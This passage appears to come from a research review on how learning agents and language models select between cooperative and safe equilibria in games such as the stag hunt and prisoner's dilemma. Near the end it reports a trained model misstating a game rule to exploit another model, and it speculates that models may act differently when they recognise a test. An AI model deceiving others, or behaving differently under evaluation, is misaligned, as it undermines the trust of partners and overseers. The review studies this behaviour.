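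The stag hunt calculation shows how this can happen. If the agents adjust the logarithm of their odds instead of their probabilities, a step of the same size changes their behaviour much less. At a starting probability of 55%, LOLA's correction, measured relative to the ordinary gradient, shrinks to about a sixteenth of its previous size. The total slope is negative again, so the agents go to hare. They would reach stag from the same starting point if they assumed a learning rate above about 0.44 instead of 0.1.

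To fix this, Zhao and colleagues limit how much each update changes the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. In its ideal form, their method treats two networks the same way if they behave identically. Practical approximations of the method learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA did. The failures with neural networks were therefore at least partly due to the update rule, not to the networks being too small to represent tit-for-tat.

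### Raising the chance of entering the better basin

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ask how much this kind of learning raises the chance of reaching a chosen equilibrium. They use Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that looks several learning steps ahead, and split its update into three parts:

update = ordinary gradient + λ(own-learning term + peer-learning term).

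The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' updates. λ sets the strength of both terms. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's own gradient is zero, so the own-learning term is zero too. The peer-learning term is usually nonzero there, so Shcherbinin and colleagues expected it to have the main effect on which equilibrium the agents reach.

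They prove that the corrections help under a condition on how they change near the target equilibrium. Let J be the matrix of the correction's derivatives at that equilibrium, and define

μ_M = −(largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2).

If μ_M is positive, the change in the correction pushes the agents back whichever way they stray from the target, and the region where convergence is guaranteed grows. The region's radius is proportional to μ + λμ_M, where μ is how strongly the ordinary gradient pulls the agents towards the target. The chance of reaching the target rises if enough starting points lie in the added region.

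The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running stag hunt, LOLA's correction gets stronger as the agents approach stag, which makes μ_M negative. Stag's basin still grows, because the correction always points towards stag.

Shcherbinin and colleagues checked whether the first correction pointed towards mutual stag hunting from each of 441 starting points, rather than measuring μ_M. On a scale where 1 means exactly towards it and −1 exactly away, the average was 0.83. From 72 of the points, Meta-MAPG reached stag where the ordinary gradient usually failed, and the reverse never happened.

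Their main comparison switched each correction on and off, with 100 runs per method in each game:

| Method | Stag hunt runs ending at stag | Repeated prisoner's dilemma runs ending in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term produced all of the improvement in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap between 32% and 37% is within the margin of error. An ordinary learner with steps of matching size reached stag only 27% of the time, so larger steps don't explain the result. In a separate test, raising λ from 0 to 5 increased the share of starting points that led to stag from 30% to 63%. But at the standard setting, most runs in both games ended at the worse outcome.

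Shcherbinin and colleagues reduce λ to zero later in training because of the problem seen in the tandem game: a correction that doesn't vanish at an equilibrium moves the resting point away from it, by an amount roughly proportional to λ. Once the agents are inside the target basin, an ordinary gradient can take them to the true equilibrium. Removing the correction won't help if they haven't yet entered the basin. In the stag hunt, the schedule made little difference, with 42.5% of runs reaching stag when λ fell to zero and 41.25% when it stayed constant.

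The benefit didn't clearly carry over to neural networks. In a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must pass ingredients over a counter, agents with the peer-learning term had the highest average score, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But almost all of that average came from one run out of 25, which scored 117 while the rest scored about zero. Ordinary learners succeeded in four runs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods led to defection. The peer-learning agents used a simplified version of the correction, so these results are weak evidence of what an exact version would do.

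### Working out the partner during an episode

An agent doesn't need a formula for its partner's updates if it can watch the partner learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent whose memory covers many consecutive episodes, with the partner updating its policy between episodes. The agent is trained to maximise its total reward over all these episodes, so it can learn to accept a loss in one episode to change the partner's behaviour in the next.

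One explanation for cooperation is mutual extortion. A learning-aware agent does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, which means rewarding cooperation just enough that the partner learns to cooperate even though the agent still sometimes defects. When two learning-aware agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. A mixed population matters because agents learn to extort by playing against ordinary learners, and this extortion leads to cooperation when they play against each other.

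*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the division between ordinary and learning-aware agents. Its agents are small recurrent networks that play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and can use the whole history of the episode. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with one round of memory and randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has, so it has to infer this from the partner's moves.

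Agents trained on this mix learned to cooperate with each other, under both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried. Two changes each led to mutual defection instead:

- The agents trained only with another learning agent.
- The agents kept the mixed partners, but learned at the start of each episode whether they were facing a fixed strategy, and if so which one.

The second change gave the agents more information but led to a worse outcome. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that has to identify its partner also has to adapt to that partner during the episode, which lets the partner influence it. An agent already told that it is facing another learner can defect from the first round. The first change is harder to interpret for one of the two training methods, because Weis and colleagues also removed the fixed strategies from that method's pretraining data.

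They tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt within an episode. They then froze its network and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With one training method, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. With the second method, it earned about 1.25. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both moved towards cooperation, though some pairs trained with the second method later fell back to defection.

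The networks had the same design in all these comparisons, so capacity can't explain why some cooperated and others defected. Cooperating in this way presumably requires a network large enough to identify its partner, but networks of that size cooperated only when their training gave them a reason to adapt.

### Changing the rewards instead

Every agent so far has cared only about its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, leave the learning rule alone and change what the agent wants. A prosocial agent maximises

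(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward.

In the running example, this agent prefers stag when its partner hunts stag with probability above (1.5 − 2α)/2.5. This threshold falls from 60% at α = 0 to 50% at α = 0.125, so an agent with α slightly above 0.125 prefers stag even when its partner chooses each action with equal probability. An agent that weighs both rewards equally has a threshold of 20%.

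Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag basin grows with either player's α, so changing one agent helps even if nobody can change the other. In the running example, with ordinary gradients and small steps, 32% of starting points lead to stag if both agents are selfish, 68% if one weighs both rewards equally, and 92% if both do. In their own simulations of two-player stag hunts, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

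One agent has less influence in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network where each played with its neighbours. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted stag, but a single prosocial agent had little effect when all five were connected to each other. In another five-player game, each player's reward was based on the lowest effort anyone made, minus a penalty for the player's own effort. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

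Prosocial aims also don't help agents discover a skill they rarely practise. In a grid-world stag hunt where the stag chases the nearest agent, making one agent prosocial had little effect. Early in training, the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. One prosocial agent helped in a harvesting game where both players gain by waiting for plants to mature, because random play often produced the reward for waiting.

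*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) keeps the agents selfish but lets them give away part of their reward. In a one-shot game, an agent always does better by keeping its reward, so the agents have stopped giving by the time they reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither randomises. Allowing gifts therefore doesn't change the game's pure-strategy equilibria.

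Gifting made the better equilibrium easier to reach in the stag hunts that Wang and colleagues studied. Hunting stag together paid 2, hunting hare paid 1, and hunting stag alone paid −2, −6 or −10, depending on the game. When hunting stag alone pays −6, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than 87.5% of the time. When agents could give gifts of 10, more starting points led both to hunt stag, and deep Q-learners also reached that outcome more often.

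Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts reduce the risk of hunting stag. But a partner's gift in a given round is the same whichever animal the recipient hunts, so it doesn't change which action is better in that round. The benefit more likely comes from how the agents' action probabilities change while they learn not to give.

### Whether foresight is enough

In the stag hunt, selfish agents can reach the better equilibrium through foresight alone, because both already prefer it and each can make stag more attractive to the other by hunting it more often. In the worked example, LOLA reaches this equilibrium from 61% of starting points, close to the 68% achieved with one prosocial agent, although both figures depend on the settings.

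In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, LOLA's correction is zero, so anticipating the partner's learning isn't enough to produce cooperation. Two prosocial agents, which weigh both rewards equally, would cooperate and get 3 each. But if only one agent is prosocial, it gets 1 and its selfish partner gets 4, whereas two selfish agents would get 2 each. Making one agent prosocial helps that agent in a stag hunt but leaves it open to exploitation here. When the game is repeated, agents with memory can protect themselves through reciprocity, which LOLA can learn without any change in the agents' aims.

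Both approaches can reduce an agent's reward if the partner never learns. If a partner keeps hunting stag 55% of the time, LOLA with the settings used above and an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally will both end up always hunting stag. Each earns an average of 1.65 a round, whereas an agent that always hunted hare would earn 1.775. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise selfish play against a partner that doesn't adapt enough. A LOLA agent could avoid this loss by estimating how fast its partner learns instead of assuming a fixed rate.

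## Size, reasoning and memory in language models

A language model learns a great deal about cooperation from human writing before it plays its first game. In most experiments, researchers put the rules in a prompt and ask a trained model for a move each round. The model can respond to earlier rounds included in the prompt, but its weights stay fixed. The results therefore show how earlier training leads the model to play, not which equilibrium two models would reach if they learned together.

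Defection is the only equilibrium in one-shot dilemmas, so cooperation rates in them don't measure equilibrium selection. The same is true of a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players know which round is the last, because defecting is best in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) compared them with standard models in a repeated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player does best in any single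 round by keeping everything, although everyone gains if everyone contributes.

Each round, the players also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Where sanctions were allowed, a player could spend a token to give another player 1 token or to take away 3. Someone who keeps all 20 tokens saves about 15.4, but would lose 18 if each of the other six players spent one token on punishing them. A believable threat of punishment would therefore make contributing worthwhile, but punishing costs the punisher a token and earns nothing back in that round.

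| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four standard models contributed an average of 15.4 tokens, and the five reasoning entries contributed 9.5. People contributed 18.3 in the earlier experiment that the researchers based their design on.

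This comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, the most generous standard model came from Meta, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Contributions rose with reasoning effort across o3-mini's three settings, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. But this trend is also weak evidence, because the high setting, like o1-preview, had only one run. The players in the high-setting run earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. They also punished more often, relative to rewarding, than any other model in the study, which probably explains the loss.

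Reasoning seems to help models find an equilibrium. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models across six families of games. The reasoning model, GPT-OSS, stayed close to equilibrium play throughout, while the other three moved further from it as the games became more complex. Equilibrium play means defecting in a one-shot dilemma, but it doesn't settle what to do in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

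### Developers, sizes and generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved much alike in competitive games, and all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. But their average cooperation rates in ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

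Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt announced the last one. Under those conditions, two players who care only about their own payoffs have no cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the cooperation rates don't show which of two equilibria the models would select. But many of the opponents played fixed strategies, and cooperating with some of them is profitable. With Affonso's standard payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 14 by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, so a high cooperation rate could come from concern for the partner or from good planning.

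Play in the last round helps separate these explanations. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a good planner would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, so it missed most of what it could have earned from partners that reciprocate.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. The published cooperation rates support this only weakly. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine models that Affonso tested as frontier models from the other sixteen, which were mostly cheaper, accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split.

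That doesn't establish that size matters more, because the two sets of models faced different opponents. The frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, while the other sixteen also played each other and themselves. Comparisons among those sixteen are fairer:

| What changed | Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-4.1 Nano, then Mini | 15.1%, 38.5% |
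| Size | GPT-5 Nano, then Mini | 1.5%, 6.3% |
| Generation | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Generation | Gemini Flash 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 without, then with | 39.8%, 39.3% |
| Reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash without, then with | 28.5%, 26.5% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 31.0%, 36.6% |

The larger model cooperated more in both size comparisons, but cooperation changed more between generations than between sizes, and in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Reasoning made little difference in these pairs, so the large gap in the public goods game may have come mainly from other differences between the models or from something particular to that game.

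Affonso suggests that the differences between developers come from the training that shapes a model's conduct. Anthropic's models, for instance, used words such as "fairness" two to three times as often as other developers' models when explaining their moves. The explanation is plausible, but developers also differ in data, model size and much else, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

### What a longer history does

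For Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one round of memory was enough to create cooperative equilibria, and two or three rounds added little on average. Language models can read a much longer history. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. They tested seven models, each playing copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, and told the players that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

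The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. In the trust game, one player hands over money that grows, and the other decides how much to return. Cooperation fell as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed high in the other ten.

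The study includes two sizes of one model, GPT-OSS, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The table shows how often each cooperated:

| Game | Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| | 120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | 20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| | 120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
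| Traveler's dilemma | 20B | 21% | 42% | 5% | 3% |
| | 120B | 2% | 93% | 100% | 13% |
| Trust game | 20B | 3% | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| | 120B | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |

Without any history, each round is in effect a one-shot game, and the larger model cooperated no more than the smaller one. With two rounds of history, it cooperated more in all four games, as we would expect if it better understood when reciprocity is possible. But with 80 rounds of history, the difference had almost disappeared in every game except the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison covers only one pair of models, with three runs per setting, so it can't establish a general effect of size.

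A preference for the risk-dominant equilibrium doesn't explain the decline, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. With a 99% chance of another round, the grim strategy risk-dominates constant defection unless T − S is more than a hundred times R − P. Cooperation is then safer and has the higher payoff, yet the smaller model stopped cooperating as its history grew.

The decline also conflicts with the theory of rare mistakes, in which a longer memory makes players harder to dislodge from an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues suggest that the record of an occasional defection and the retaliation that follows stays in a language model's prompt for many rounds and makes further defection more likely.

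They tested this explanation in the trust game by replacing 78 of the 80 rounds in the prompt with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models even though the prompt was as long as before, so the content of the history matters, not just its length. However, any player that reciprocates would respond the same way, so the test doesn't explain why cooperation declined in the real histories.

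Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the trust game 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it gave only its decision. But written reasoning helped Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game with the same length of history. The model contributed 53% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. When it didn't, the players earned only what they would have if nobody had contributed.

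Liu and colleagues think the models that keep cooperating do so because they reason about the future rather than the past. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the fine-tuning. However, 98% of the explanations they selected ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about the future. Playing it against a partner that always defects would help distinguish these two possibilities.

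### Games with a safe and a better equilibrium

Dilemmas with a known end can't show whether a model would give up safety for a better equilibrium. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game with both a safe equilibrium and a better one. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If contributions total at least 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone loses them all with probability p.

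Contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever the risk p is below 1. When p is above one half, the group can also reach the target in equilibrium, which leaves it better off than if no one contributed. The game then resembles a stag hunt, because contributing benefits a player only if enough others also contribute.

Consider just two plans: contribute a fair share of 20, or contribute nothing. If all five partners contribute their share, a fair-share player ends with 20. If any partner contributes nothing, the group misses the target and the fair-share player ends with 20(1 − p) on average. A player who contributes nothing ends with 40(1 − p) on average, because the group then always falls short. The fair share is therefore the better plan when the chance that all five partners contribute is above

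(1 − p)/p.

This threshold is 67% at p = 0.6 and 11% at p = 0.9. Below p = 0.5, contributing can't raise a player's expected payoff even if the partners are certain to contribute. A model that responded to the payoffs should therefore contribute nothing at low risk, sometimes contribute at moderate risk and usually contribute at high risk.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where contributing could only lower their payoff. If the experiment had tested only high risks, these models would have appeared to select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but the zero-risk games suggest they were defaulting to equal shares regardless of risk.

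The models may have understood the game. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate prompts which plan paid more, several models answered correctly at different risk levels but kept contributing about the same amount. Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" from the instructions didn't change this. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

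Affonso's games include two ordinary stag hunts. Under the published payoffs, stag is the better choice only when the partner hunts it more than 67% of the time in one game and more than 75% in the other, so hare is risk-dominant in both. The published coordination rate counts any matching choices as a success, whether both players hunt stag or both hunt hare, so it can't show which equilibrium the models preferred or whether larger models chose differently.

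Models' attitudes to risk are indirect evidence about which equilibrium they would reach. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models choices between lotteries. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their average payoff at the lowest stakes and about 15% below it at $10 million. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, were close to risk-neutral at all stakes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model in the running stag hunt example discounted the average payoff of hunting stag by 15% but did not discount that of hunting hare. It would hunt stag only if it thought the probability of its partner doing so was above 73%, compared with 60% without the discount.

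This would push the frontier models towards the safe equilibrium at high stakes. But a stag hunt, unlike a lottery, has no stated odds, so a model has to judge what its partner will do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), in which language models play a stag hunt, cautions that classical theories of equilibrium selection don't establish that these models form beliefs in the way the theories assume.

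### Incentives or wording

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scale of the payoffs affects how language models play a prisoner's dilemma with ten announced rounds. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes neither the best replies nor the equilibria, so models that responded only to incentives would play the same way at every scale. The researchers also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

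The first two columns of numbers show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two show how many percentage points more the "cooperative" players cooperated than the "selfish" ones, first at factors of 0.1 or less and then at larger factors:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Small payoffs | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
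| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were very small and mostly cooperated when they were larger. A Boltzmann learner would change in the opposite direction in a one-shot dilemma, because larger payoffs have the same effect on it as a lower temperature and would make it defect more often.

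The instructions about character often had the opposite of their intended effect. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. A researcher who used only one scale and one set of instructions could easily mistake an effect of wording for a model's general willingness to cooperate.

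Results for Llama-3.3-70B differ just as widely between studies. It was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, and it cooperated almost every time in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma once it could see any history. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 20% of the time, and did so more often after a partner defected than after one cooperated. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, and Liu and colleagues told their models to aim for long-term reward.

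Familiarity with famous games is another problem. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with neutral letters, but a model could still recognise the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which many texts use for the prisoner's dilemma. Larger models have probably memorised more of those texts, so they may appear to reason better when they are partly recalling an answer. A model that identifies a prompt as a likely test might also behave differently than it would in real use. It could give the considerate answer that evaluators seem likely to want, or the textbook answer, so identifying a test could raise or lower cooperation.

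### Selecting models and training them together

Even after training ends, a population of models can change if people keep the models that earn more and drop the others. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed groups. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because everyone in a group faces the same risk and whoever contributes less keeps more. When they drew groups at random from a larger population and the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share. That model's groups reached the target more often, which could make up for its lower earnings within a group.

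In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models against each other by reinforcement learning. One of their games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the name removed and the moves labelled A and B. Earlier training had left models from several families cooperative enough to begin by earning more than mutual defectors do, but they all drifted to defection as each learned to increase its own reward.

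The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, one player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and they have to exchange messages to find out who has which value. The players earn most in the long run by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. After ordinary training, the models told the truth about their values, but each still claimed all the coins.

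LOLA's corrections for a partner's learning take too much computation for a large language model, so Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. An ordinary learner reinforces its move at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹(t). Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage, A²(t):

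A¹(t) + βγ A²(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k), summed over earlier times k.

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. If earlier rounds went better than expected for the learner, the sum is positive and the learner reinforces moves that help its partner. If they went worse than expected, the sum is negative and it reinforces moves that hurt its partner. This encourages reciprocity without changing either player's rewards.

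In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 a round with each other, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. The table shows the results in Trust-and-Split, where every agent started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Trained to increase | Reward with its own kind | Reward with a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
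| Its own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents that valued both players' rewards equally did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were protected against greedy partners. Since all the agents started from the same model, its size can't explain why only some learned to cooperate.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs failed and produced malformed text.

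They also trained the small Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes misstated the rule that determined who valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for less. When the opponent was a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, exploitation brought no benefit, and the new learner came to cooperate.
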